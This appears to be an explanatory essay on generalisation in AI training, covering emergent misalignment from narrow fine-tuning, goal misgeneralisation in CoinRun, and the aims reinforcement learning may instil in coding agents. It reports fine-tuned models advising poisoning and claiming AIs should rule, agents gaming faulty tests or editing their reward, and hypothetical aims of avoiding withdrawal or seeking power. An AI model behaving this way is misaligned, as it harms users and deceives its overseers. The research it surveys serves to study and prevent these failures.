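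The lower threshold arises because separate parts of the network start to learn the two solutions, and whichever predicts better early on receives more of the later training. When Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks from different random starting points on about 94 chains, some learned the general rule quickly, and others had not learned it after 50,000 steps. With the same network design and data, slowing down only the part that learns the general rule roughly doubled the threshold.

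Near the threshold, two networks with the same design, objective and data can learn solutions of different generality, so the data alone are not enough to predict which solution a network will learn. For example, a formula based only on training length and the number of tasks gives both networks the same odds of learning the general rule.

Gibson and colleagues also looked inside the networks. To apply the general rule, a network finds earlier appearances of the current state and checks what followed them. To recognise a chain, it averages information from the whole sequence into a summary of which chain is running. When the researchers replaced this summary with one from a different chain's sequence, the network made predictions for that chain instead. The narrow and general descriptions therefore correspond to different mechanisms as well as different predictions.

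### Counting tasks in ordinary text

For these artificial problems, researchers can often use a network's data, design and length of training to predict how general a solution it will learn. Psychologists who reason forward from adaptive problems have rarely been able to make comparable predictions. A toy model of reward-seeking has a similar threshold, so the approach is not limited to regression. But it depends on knowing which solutions to compare.

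Raventós and colleagues knew both formulas because they had created the tasks. Nobody has a similar list of tasks for the text that language models learn from, and they note that it is unclear how to divide such text into tasks. Translating French into English and translating Italian into English could be one task or two, or many if legal documents and poems count separately. We have to choose how generally to describe tasks before we can count them, so we can't use a threshold expressed as a number of tasks to decide how general the description should be. In the regression experiments, the researchers chose to count each set of weights as one task.

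The trade-off between loss and complexity has the same difficulty. It would be hard to write a program for "predict what a well-informed author would say", let alone measure the length of the shortest one. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) applies a related formula to a language model that has to work out the structure of a network of connections from its prompt. The formula weighs evidence against complexity, but it still compares a fixed set of hypotheses about how the prompt was generated.

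If the right solution is missing from the list, a formula like the one Wurgaft and colleagues used will still divide all the weight among the listed solutions. They guarded against this by checking how well any mixture of their two solutions could match the network, and excluded the early part of training, when none did. Such a check can reveal that a solution is missing but can't identify it. For Markov chains, Gibson and colleagues needed four candidate solutions, because a network could recognise or generalise using either single states or pairs of states.

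The experiments still give a reason to expect that training on more varied tasks will favour general solutions and long training on a few tasks will favour narrow ones. But these networks started with random parameters. A language model has already learned many general patterns before fine-tuning, so even a small, narrow dataset might strengthen one of them.

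## Fine-tuning on bad medical advice: a narrow lesson or a general one

Suppose someone fine-tunes a finished chatbot on several thousand medical questions, each with an answer that sounds competent but would harm the patient. The objective is still to predict the next token of each answer. Every example fits two descriptions of the task, "give bad medical advice" and "be harmful generally".

A model that learned the narrow task would mislead people about their medicines but still give sound advice about money and suggest something harmless to a bored person. A model that learned the general task might recommend fraud to someone who asked about money and a dangerous stunt to someone who was bored. Both models would answer medical questions the same way, so the training data can't show which one training will produce. To find out, researchers have to ask the model about subjects other than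 medicine and count the harmful answers.

### From insecure code to bad advice

Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit research group, found in early 2025 that such training can have broad effects. They fine-tuned several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code containing an unmentioned security flaw. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote that AIs should rule the world and suggested poisoning an annoying husband with antifreeze. It gave misaligned answers (harmful ones that its developers had trained it to avoid) 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never did. Betley and colleagues coined the term emergent misalignment for broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on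 narrowly harmful examples.

The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that the research team surveyed AI safety researchers before publishing its results. Owain Evans, who leads Truthful AI, said that those surveyed hadn't seen the results and did not expect them. *On Emergent Misalignment* quotes this in reply to people who called the finding obvious after reading it. The survey is better evidence of what could have been predicted than the reactions of people who already knew the result. Those surveyed had more to go on than a psychologist who reasons forward from ancestral problems, because the objective and the data were both on record, but they still misjudged how general the lesson would be.

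Advice had a larger effect than code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI generated 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. Wrong answers in any field made the model broadly misaligned, and subtly wrong ones had a slightly larger effect. For example, a model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. Correct answers had no such effect, so fine-tuning on a single subject isn't enough to cause broad misalignment.

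Wang and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million dictionary entries to find the entries that became more active after fine-tuning. One of these, which they called a "toxic persona", had an especially strong effect. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced misalignment. This suggests that fine-tuning strengthens a pattern the model already had, but it doesn't explain why training would do that instead of producing a new habit confined to medicine.

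### Why the general solution is easier to learn

Anna Soligo and colleagues addressed this question in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026). To compare the two solutions, they first had to produce a model that gave bad advice only about medicine. They did this by adding a penalty for changing the model's behaviour elsewhere:

total loss = loss on the medical examples + λ × *D*

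*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions on non-medical questions have moved from the original model's, and λ is its weight. *D* is zero if the predictions haven't changed. If the original model gave a safe answer a probability of 0.9 and a harmful one 0.1, and the new model gives each 0.5, then *D* is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. The penalty worked, so a narrow solution exists and the model can learn it.

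Soligo and colleagues then compared the efficiency and stability of the two solutions. A solution is more efficient if it reaches a lower loss on the medical examples for the same amount of change to the model's parameters. It is more stable if small disturbances to the parameters raise the loss less. The general solution did better on both measures. A practical consequence, reported in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025), is that a little further training without the penalty is enough for the misalignment to spread again.

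It may seem odd that a general policy could do better on medical questions than a policy made for them. A toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose fine-tuning can adjust two numbers, both starting at zero. One, *g*, makes the model more harmful on every question, and the other, *m*, makes it more harmful on medical questions only. The model already has a strong general concept of harmful behaviour, so *g* has three times the effect of *m*:

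- harmfulness on medical questions = 3*g* + *m*
- harmfulness on other questions = 3*g*

Let the probability of a harmful answer be 1/(1 + *e*^−*s*), where *s* is the harmfulness score, so that a score of 0 means 50%. The table compares three ways of changing the model, where the size of a change is √(*g*² + *m*²):

| Solution | *g* | *m* | Size of change | Harmful medical answers | Harmful answers elsewhere |
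|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.63 | 88% | 86% |
| Narrow, same size | 0 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 65% | 50% |
| Narrow, same medical result | 0 | 2 | 2 | 88% | 50% |

For the same amount of change, the general solution fits the medical examples better, and the narrow one needs more than three times as much change to fit them equally well. Gradient descent finds the general solution simply because each step changes *g* three times as much as *m*. If a penalty were used to reach the narrow solution and then removed, the next step would again raise *g* faster than *m*, and harmful answers would spread to other questions.

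In the toy model, the narrow solution can match the general one if the change is large enough. The general solution's advantage therefore matters most when training is short or allows only small changes, as is common in fine-tuning. In the regression experiments, the narrow solution was more complex but had lower loss, so long training could eventually favour it. If the general solution has lower loss and also needs a smaller change, there is no such reason to expect longer fine-tuning to favour the narrow one. Still, Soligo and colleagues compared the general solution with the narrow one that their penalty produced, and a different method might find a better narrow solution.

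### Teaching only the narrow lesson

Kaczér and colleagues tested several ways to keep fine-tuning from spreading harm. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 5,400 medical questions with subtly harmful answers, then tested it on general questions and on medical questions it hadn't seen:

| Training | Harmful answers to general questions | Harmful answers to medical questions |
|---|---|---|
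| None | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Bad medical advice | 19.75% | 51.73% |
| The same, with a penalty for changing | 1.58% | 35.77% |
| The same, with random good examples added | 4.42% | 52.00% |
| The same, with selected good examples added | 1.48% | 52.35% |

The penalty reduced general harm but also made the model worse at learning the medical lesson. This is unsurprising, because Kaczér and colleagues applied the penalty to the medical examples, where the model was supposed to change.

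The selected examples, which were ordinary questions with good answers, worked better and added only 5% to the training data. Kaczér and colleagues chose answers that were much less probable under deliberately misaligned models than under an aligned one. They also left out refusals, which had made the model less coherent. None of the misaligned models used for the selection had been trained on the medical data.

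With these examples added, "be harmful generally" still fits every bad medical answer but not the good answers to other questions, so it no longer has the lowest loss. An engineer can therefore teach the narrow lesson by including cases in which the two descriptions predict different answers. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the same method also reduced general harm by over 90% for models trained on insecure code, bad legal advice and bad security advice.

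Harm in medicine and harm elsewhere are separate problems for this model by the standard Griffiths applied to predators, since training can change one and leave the other mostly unchanged. Ordinary fine-tuning changes both because that is easier than changing only one.

### The kind of request matters as well as the subject

Some descriptions fall between the two extremes, such as "give bad advice on any subject". Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested how misalignment spreads across domains (the subject of a question) and tasks (the kind of response requested). They combined three domains (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising) to make 12 datasets. They then fine-tuned a model on harmful answers from one dataset at a time and tested it on all 12.

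| What the model learns | Financial advice | Summary of a medical text |
|---|---|---|
| Give bad medical advice | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Give bad advice on any subject | Harmful | Unchanged |
| Be harmful generally | Harmful | Harmful |

Misalignment spread widely, but it generally spread more to the same task in another domain than to another task in the same domain. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice therefore comes closer to teaching "give bad advice" than "be harmful about medicine". Misalignment also spread strongly between advice and tutoring, possibly because both involve telling someone what to do.

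Some of this difference may arise because questions vary in how much room they leave for a fluent, harmful answer. A question about a risky investment leaves plenty, while a request to summarise a passage about mathematics leaves little. Askin and colleagues had a language model rate how much room each question left, and questions with higher ratings did get more harmful answers. In another experiment, a second model learned by copying the predictions of a model that had trained on harmful medical tutoring. It gave harmful answers to 65.2% of medical tutoring questions but 74.8% of medical advice questions. A low rate of harmful answers on summaries therefore doesn't prove that the model has learned to be harmless when summarising.

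Askin and colleagues controlled for these differences by inventing an artificial language. Each input was a sequence of hidden steps, and each task had two acceptable answers, such as giving the last step or the first. They trained a small model to prefer one answer in every domain, then fine-tuned it to prefer the other in a single domain. The switch again spread more readily between similar tasks than between similar domains. It also spread further when the model had learned the task well. They suggest that a model handles a well-learned task in much the same way in every domain, so a change in one domain affects the others. The pattern is clear but comes from only six tasks.

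Neither answer in the artificial language is harmful, and the model had no human characters to imitate, so a toxic persona can't be the only reason that the effects of narrow training spread. Shared mechanisms for a task can be enough to cause this, but they would not explain why a model trained on car advice suggests robbing a bank.

The task mattered much less for undoing the damage than for causing it. Training on good answers from almost any of the 12 datasets brought harmful answers close to zero, whichever dataset had caused the problem. Wang and colleagues likewise used 200 harmless examples to remove the misalignment caused by insecure code. These models therefore seem to generalise at a coarser grain when they recover good behaviour than when they lose it.

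### What the model had learned before

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues searched for narrower solutions without adding a penalty or new data. They fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice and varied the step size during training. Some schedules repeatedly raised and lowered it, which can move a model from one solution to another. None of the schedules produced a model that behaved clearly better on other questions at the same or a lower training loss. In most of their experiments, harm outside the narrow data increased as the loss on that data fell. This agrees with Soligo and colleagues' result, but changing the step size is a weak way to look for narrow solutions because it does not favor them.

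Zhang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning affects a model's answers to some questions much more than others, and that these differences partly existed before fine-tuning. They could predict between 20% and 50% of the variation in how harmful the fine-tuned model's answers would be from its internal response to each question before fine-tuning. The harmfulness of its answers also correlated weakly with the harmfulness of the pretrained model's answers, before any training as an assistant. The remaining variation must come from other sources, including the fine-tuning data.

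One of their results fits neither description well. They collected real chemistry questions from a website and trained one model on the most popular answers and another on the least popular. Both became broadly misaligned, though the unpopular answers had the larger effect. Popular answers to chemistry questions contain little that would teach a model to be harmful. Fine-tuning may also weaken earlier safety training just by changing the model, and some of what researchers count as a general lesson could be this kind of forgetting. Forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because fine-tuning on correct advice did no such damage in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

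A reduction in refusals can spread in a similar way. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) trained models to stop refusing requests in one area, such as cybersecurity, and found that the models sometimes refused less in other areas too. The areas most at risk were those that the model represented similarly to the trained area in its earlier layers. The relevant similarity is therefore between the model's own representations, which need not match the categories people use to label a dataset.

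### How broad is broad?

Everyone who studies emergent misalignment agrees that it is broad, but they count different things. Hao and Andrews (2026), in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, distinguished three cases, using a model trained on risky financial advice:

- The model gives risky financial advice to someone who asks for financial advice.
- It answers an open question, such as "What is your wish?", with risky financial advice.
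- It becomes harmful across the board, for example by expressing hostility to humans.

They count only general harmfulness as emergent and regard the answer to the open question as a kind of overfitting. When they gave the judging model these distinctions and a description of the training data, it rated fewer answers as misaligned. Many of the answers it no longer counted were merely out of place, as when a model trained on fiction replied to a serious question with a story. Replying to their post, Betley agreed that such answers matter when comparing how misaligned two models are, but thought they matter less when deciding whether the effect exists.

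The standard questions can blur this distinction. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) points out that one of them asks how to make a quick buck, so a model trained on risky financial advice can give a harmful answer within the subject it was trained on. The effect is still substantial on questions from outside the training domains. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that a model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time on 168 such questions. But *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that a model trained on bad career advice did worst on questions about safety and harm, which were closest to its training data.

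This is a dispute about grain. If domains are subjects, a model that goes from recommending the wrong vitamin to recommending a pyramid scheme has moved far from its training domain. If domains are kinds of request, it has barely left that domain, because it gave bad advice both times. On that second view, the jump from insecure code to murder is more impressive, and it also happens less often. Askin and colleagues' results give the second view some support, since the kind of request generally mattered more than the subject. They don't refute the first view, because "give bad advice on any subject" is still much broader than anything in a medical dataset.

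"Harmful generally" is a coarse description too. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, divided it into eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination, flattery and dangerous instructions. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and left out any test question that shared a subject with the training data. For each behaviour, they measured the shift as a share of the room for it to increase:

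shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

A rise from 50% to 60% therefore counts as 0.2, the same as a rise from 0% to 20%.

The eight behaviours rose together only to some extent, which suggests that the models had not simply become more or less harmful. The usual score, from eight open questions, was a good guide to the average shift. But of the pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour. Fine-tuning on insecure code gave an average score of zero on the usual questions across the eight models, but it produced a shift of 0.18 in discrimination, a broader effect that the usual score alone would have missed.

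The shift also varied widely between models. With the same 13 datasets, it averaged 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Some of Ministral's shift may reflect lost ability, since it also did worse on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Qwen's small shift may be due to the fine-tuning method, which left much of its unusual architecture unchanged. Even so, the results suggest that emergent misalignment depends on the model as well as the data, and that some models generalise more broadly than others from the same bad medical advice.

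### Narrow rules in Claude's constitution

The same kind of generalisation affects how developers try to teach good behaviour. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude. It describes the values and conduct Anthropic wants Claude to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. An earlier version listed principles, while the new one explains the reasons behind them, because Anthropic wants Claude to apply broad principles in new situations instead of following specific rules mechanically. It keeps a few absolute rules for the most dangerous cases, such as helping someone build a biological weapon.

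Anthropic writes in Claude's constitution that training Claude in even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on its understanding of who it is. This closely resembles emergent misalignment. Anthropic's example is a rule to recommend professional help whenever someone discusses an emotional topic, even when this doesn't serve the person. Claude might learn from this rule that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. As with the medical data, the developer intends a narrow lesson, but the model may learn a general one that fits the same examples.

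Joe Carlsmith, who helped write the constitution, made the connection to insecure code in a talk at Yale Law School in March 2026, speaking only for himself. He described a hypothesis that a model trained on code with hidden flaws in effect infers what kind of person would write it, and then behaves like that person in other ways. He acknowledged that the evidence is at an early stage and far less rigorous than such decisions deserve.

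The experiments support part of this reasoning by showing that the effects of narrow training can spread. Wang and colleagues' toxic persona suggests that one way they spread is through the model's character. But the experiments mostly used harmful answers, whereas a rule about recommending professional help is at worst unhelpful. None of them compared a model trained on rules with one trained on reasons. Kaczér and colleagues' results also suggest that a developer could keep a rule narrow in another way, by adding examples of cases where it shouldn't apply.

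## A coding agent's reward: what reinforcement learning selects for

When developers fine-tune a model on medical answers, they give it the answers to copy, but in reinforcement learning they give it only a score. The model, usually called an agent in this setting, tries actions, receives a reward based on the results, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to a high reward. Two agents can earn the same reward for different reasons, and people may not notice the difference until the agents' surroundings change.

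### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example is CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and lava to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the far right, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 points for getting the coin, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When they moved the coin to a random place, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging the obstacles. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent kept its skills but used them for something other than what the reward measured.

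Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A program that only moved and jumped to the right did nearly as well, at 55.50%, because the coin often lay in its path. The trained agent's small advantage probably came from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in plain view behind it.

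The agent might have learned "reach the wall" rather than "go right", since the coin had always been beside a wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time. But their training method also produces a critic, a component that estimates how much reward is still to come and guides the agent's learning. The critic's estimates were highest beside the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference. Training on one reward had therefore led the component that chooses actions to go right and the critic to value reaching the wall, although the two shared part of the same network.

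In CoinRun, the rival descriptions name properties that always occurred together. Langosco and colleagues also built a maze where the descriptions name stages of a causal chain. The agent collected keys and used them to open chests, and only opening chests earned reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless.

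Goal misgeneralisation fell sharply when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, reports that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. The original 100,000 levels varied in other ways, but not in the coin's position, which was what separated the two descriptions. How much variety an agent needs also depends on the task. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese, the agent kept heading for the top right corner, where the cheese was originally placed, unless the cheese had appeared over quite a large area during training.

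Armstrong and colleagues tried a different remedy, a program that compared the training levels with some new ones, without information about what earned reward in the new ones. It produced two candidate goals, getting the coin and reaching the right-hand side, and a person chose between them by looking at a picture of each. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent that pursued both goals, without any human choice, got it in 65.42%. The method is promising where a person can recognise the intended goal in a picture, which is harder when the task is to write good software.

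### From correct code to deployment

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. The essay analyses which patterns inside a language model gain influence as the model learns to write code by reinforcement learning. A pattern gains influence if it leads to actions that cause training to strengthen it. Some patterns favour whatever actions seem likely to bring about a particular result, such as a passed test. That result can be called the pattern's aim. Mallen and Shlegeris use such aims to predict behaviour without assuming that the network contains anything resembling a desire.

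Their agent's reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model, a second model that judges the answer. This reward is one stage in a longer chain. The agent writes code, the tests pass and the reward model approves, the agent gets reward, and training strengthens the patterns responsible. Those patterns then influence what the finished model does in deployment, when people are using it, and this has further consequences. The agent could acquire an aim at any of these stages:

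| Aim | Behaviour in training | Behaviour in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Write correct code | Loses reward whenever a test is wrong | Writes correct code |
| Pass the tests | Satisfies even faulty tests, but may neglect the reward model | Games any tests it finds |
| Get reward | Does whatever scores best | Unclear, but perhaps acts as though still in training |
| Be deployed | Does whatever scores best, if that leads to deployment | Avoids anything that might get it withdrawn |
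| Gain something later | Does whatever scores best, if that leads to deployment | Seeks lasting power when it gets the chance |

An invented example shows how the aims compete. Suppose a task has five tests, one of which expects a wrong answer, and the reward model gives up to 3 points:

| Code | Tests passed | Reward model | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Copies the expected outputs without solving the problem | 5 | 1 | 6 |
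| Correct, with a special case for the faulty test | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |

An agent that aims only at correct code scores 7 points. One that aims only at passing tests has no reason to prefer the third program to the second, so it may write the second and score 6. Agents that aim at reward, at deployment or at some later gain will all write the third program and score 7.5. So will an agent that combines two narrow aims, passing tests and getting a high score from the reward model. Mallen and Shlegeris call such combinations kludges. If the developers corrected the faulty test, correct code would score the full 8 points, and an agent with the aim they intended would score as high as any other.

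Whether training strengthens an aim can also depend on what the agent is able to do. Suppose an agent aims to raise the reward recorded in a log file. If it can't edit the file, it has to earn the reward, so training strengthens the aim. An agent that can edit the file may instead raise the recorded number without affecting the reward that training uses, in which case training doesn't strengthen the aim.

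For the frog's prey detector, descriptions of different stages could all be true, because the detector has only one way of getting food. But a capable agent may find another way to reach a later stage. An agent that aims at reward can stop writing code if it finds an easier way to get reward, whereas one that aims at correct code has no reason to stop. Descriptions of different stages therefore conflict for a capable agent, because they predict different behaviour once it finds an easier way.

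Several aims can earn the highest reward, so other factors must determine which one an agent learns. Mallen and Shlegeris list some of them. A single general aim may be simpler for a network to represent than many narrow ones, but narrow habits are quicker to carry out. An agent that seeks reward only to serve a later goal has to do extra reasoning, and training might gradually remove this reasoning because it never affects the reward. The aims that score best may also never develop, because many models finish reinforcement learning without trying forms of cheating that would have earned more reward, and remain close to what they learned from text.

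Another argument is that there are many possible long-term goals, nearly all of which would lead an agent to behave well until deployment, but few ways of aiming at reward itself. This counting argument has a grain problem, because dividing goals more finely can make the count as large as one likes. "Make paperclips" and "make steel paperclips", for example, could be one goal or two. Turning the count into a probability requires knowing how likely training is to produce each goal.

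### Reward, return and deployment

Aiming at reward can itself be divided more finely, as Mallen argued in January 2026 in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*. An agent might aim at reward on the episode, where an episode is a group of actions that share a reward. Or it might aim at the return on its current action, which is what training uses to decide how much to strengthen that action. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, the return on an action at step *t* is:

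*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

- *r*ₜ is the reward the agent receives at step *t*.
- γ is a discount between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1.

Suppose an agent fixes a bug by choosing an approach, writing the code and running it. A quick patch earns 4 and a full repair earns 10, but the reward comes only at the end and γ is 1. Each action's return then equals the final reward, so an agent with either aim would choose the repair. Developers usually train language models with one reward at the end, so this kind of training can't separate the two aims.

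Now suppose that the patch earns its 4 points immediately, while the repair still earns its 10 at the third step, and that γ is 0.5:

| Approach | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total reward | Return on the first action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick patch | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Full repair | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 |

If "reward on the episode" means the total reward, an agent that aims at it should choose the repair, and an agent that aims at the return on its first action should choose the patch. Training strengthens actions according to their return, so it would favour the patch. The two aims can also lead to different choices if developers score each action separately or limit how much a single update can change an action's probability.

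Whether an agent cares only about the return on its current action or about reward on the whole episode could affect how dangerous it is. Seizing control of a company's computers would take many steps, so an agent that cared only about its current action would have less reason to work towards it. If the agent aims at reward on the episode, the danger also depends on how long the episode is. An episode may be a single answer, but several conversations can share a reward, and an agent might treat its whole deployment as one episode. Saying that an agent "seeks reward" is therefore incomplete without specifying over what stretch of activity.

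Aiming at deployment is different from aiming at reward, and developers can tell the two apart with a test if the agent believes what they say. They give the agent control of its own training on an isolated computer and tell it truthfully that it can set its reward as high as it likes. An agent that aims at reward should accept, even if it knows that the developers will then refuse to deploy it, while one that aims at deployment should decline. But an agent that only wants to write correct code would presumably decline too, so a refusal doesn't show that the developers got what they intended. Mallen warns that if developers keep retraining models until they pass such tests, they may be selecting for the aim of being deployed.

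These cases are idealised, and Mallen expects real models to have mixtures of motives with blurred boundaries. But the division further weakens the counting argument, because "seek reward" is also a family of aims, rather than a single aim to set against countless long-term goals.

### Reward as a source of habits

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (July 2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that agents probably wouldn't come to aim mainly at reward. He treated reward as a signal that changes an agent, not as something the agent is trying to get. Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that produced the action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The robot can become very good at tidying without representing the button.

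Turner anticipates the reply that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. He answers that if a robot gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects equally for getting reward, reaching the goal and reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected for reproductive success but did not produce animals that aim at it. He also thinks that an intelligent robot that already cared about tidying would avoid pressing its own button, because that might replace its aim with a desire to press buttons.

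The argument about selection is sound. In Sober's terms, reward caused the patterns to spread, but this doesn't establish what the patterns are aimed at. Turner's stronger prediction, that reward will not be an agent's main aim, depends on what the agent has learned beforehand. His robot has no concept of reward when training begins, and it has formed other habits by the time it could learn one. A language model has already been trained on text about reward, graders and tests before reinforcement learning starts, so training can strengthen a thought such as "the grader will like this" from the beginning. Turner noted in 2022 that he hadn't analysed this case. He has since said that it makes reward-seeking more likely than he thought then, though he still doesn't expect ordinary reinforcement learning to produce it spontaneously.

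Turner also distinguishes an agent that games its tests from one that aims at the reward signal itself. Copying expected outputs into a program is an unintended way to do a task, and an agent might do it out of habit. He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. Anthropic tried to lead Claude by small steps from flattering users to editing its own reward function, and Claude edited it in well under 1% of trials. This is some evidence for Turner's view, but the model was much weaker than today's models.

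Mallen and Shlegeris disagree with Turner less than the titles suggest. A bundle of habits that suits the training tasks is an example of what they call a kludge, and in their model it can earn as much reward as any other pattern. They differ from Turner mainly over whether such habits or a general aim of scoring well is more likely. Habits work well on familiar tasks, but on a new kind of task an agent may have no suitable habit and still know what would score well. Training would then strengthen the general aim. That aim has less of an advantage if developers use only a few kinds of reward, because a separate habit for each would be enough.

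Their model also leaves out the order of events in training. An agent that is caught trying one form of cheating early on may never try a subtler version that would have earned reward, so its final aims depend on that order as well as on what earns the most reward. Mallen wrote in 2026 that the most important omission is reflection. An agent that thinks about its aims, or shares notes with other copies of itself, might change those aims after training, and he thinks this could be the main influence on what AI systems aim at. The causal chain would then predict only the aims they start with.

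### When varied tasks favour reward-seeking

A toy model from March 2026 tries to work out when general reward-seeking would win against skills that work in only one environment. It divides an agent's attempts at a task into those in which it reasons about getting reward and those in which it doesn't. Its average reward is then:

*R* = *pS* + (1 − *p*)*L*

- *p* is the probability that the agent reasons about reward.
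- *S* is its average reward when it does.
- *L* is its average reward when it doesn't, which the model calls local skill.

Suppose an agent reasons about reward in a fraction *p* = 1% of attempts, and its average reward is *S* = 0.6 when it does and *L* = 0.3 when it doesn't. Its overall average is 0.303. Training raises *p*, because attempts that involve reasoning about reward score higher, but it also raises *L* as the agent gets better at the task itself. If *L* reaches *S* while *p* is still small, reasoning about reward loses its advantage and remains rare.

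Training in many environments can change the result. A trick for one kind of puzzle may be useless in another, while the habit of asking how an answer will be graded could help in both. Suppose that training in one environment adds 0.5 to the log-odds of reasoning about reward before local skill catches up. That raises *p* only from 1% to about 1.6%. If ten environments each added 0.5, and the gains carried over fully, *p* would reach about 60%. The toy model is more complicated, because the gains change as *p* does. An agent that starts out reasoning about reward less often needs more environments to reach the same *p*.

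Nobody has tested the model against the training of a real system, and its results depend mostly on its assumptions. Reasoning about reward has to yield higher reward at the start, and in the clearest version it also has to carry over between environments while local skills hardly do. But useful skills that have nothing to do with reward, such as arithmetic and careful debugging, also carry over to many tasks. If they carry over as easily as reasoning about reward, adding environments needn't favour reward-seeking.

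The toy model suggests why greater variety has different effects in different experiments. In the regression experiments, more tasks led networks to a general method. In CoinRun, more varied levels led agents to the intended goal, because getting the coin was the only goal that earned reward wherever the coin was placed. A coding agent may train in hundreds of environments whose tests are faulty in different ways. Correct code then won't always earn the most reward, but doing whatever the grader rewards will. Variety favours whatever stays the same across the training environments, so it helps developers only if that is what they want.

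### Asking for bad behaviour during training

An agent that has learned to special-case faulty tests might aim to pass tests, or it might aim to do what its developers want and have wrongly learned that they want special cases. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that these two agents would behave differently if the developers convinced them that special cases were unwanted. This suggests that what an agent learns from a reward may depend on the instructions it has when it earns the reward.

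*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar idea by fine-tuning models on example answers. In one experiment, the researchers trained a small model, Qwen 2, on programming problems whose solutions all passed the one test shown in the problem by copying in its expected output. Normally a model trained on such data learns to cheat. But the researchers added an instruction to each training problem that asked for code that would pass the test shown and fail on other inputs. They then removed the instruction and tested the model on new problems, with two hidden tests for each.

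The model cheated less and solved more problems correctly than one trained on the same solutions without the instruction. With two of the four instructions tested, it also solved more than it had before training. Every solution it trained on was a cheat, but it could still learn from them how to follow a request and lay out a program. Unrelated instructions, such as not to write in C#, worked much worse, so changing the prompt between training and testing doesn't explain the effect by itself.

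The solutions were the same in both versions, but they fitted different descriptions. A cheat is an example of "cheat when asked to write code" without the instruction, and of "do as the user asks" with it. In the bad-advice experiments, researchers kept a lesson narrow by adding examples of good behaviour elsewhere, whereas here they did so without adding any examples.

Wichers and colleagues found similar effects in three other experiments. In one, which resembled CoinRun, they trained a model to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. Every training review that mentioned ambience scored 3 or 4, and every other review scored 2 or less. They then tested the model on reviews with the opposite pattern. Telling the model about the pattern during training made it rely on the pattern less afterwards, and the best instruction recovered most of the lost accuracy. In the other two experiments, one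 model became less likely to agree with users' wrong answers to maths problems, and another became less abusive in its replies to online posts.

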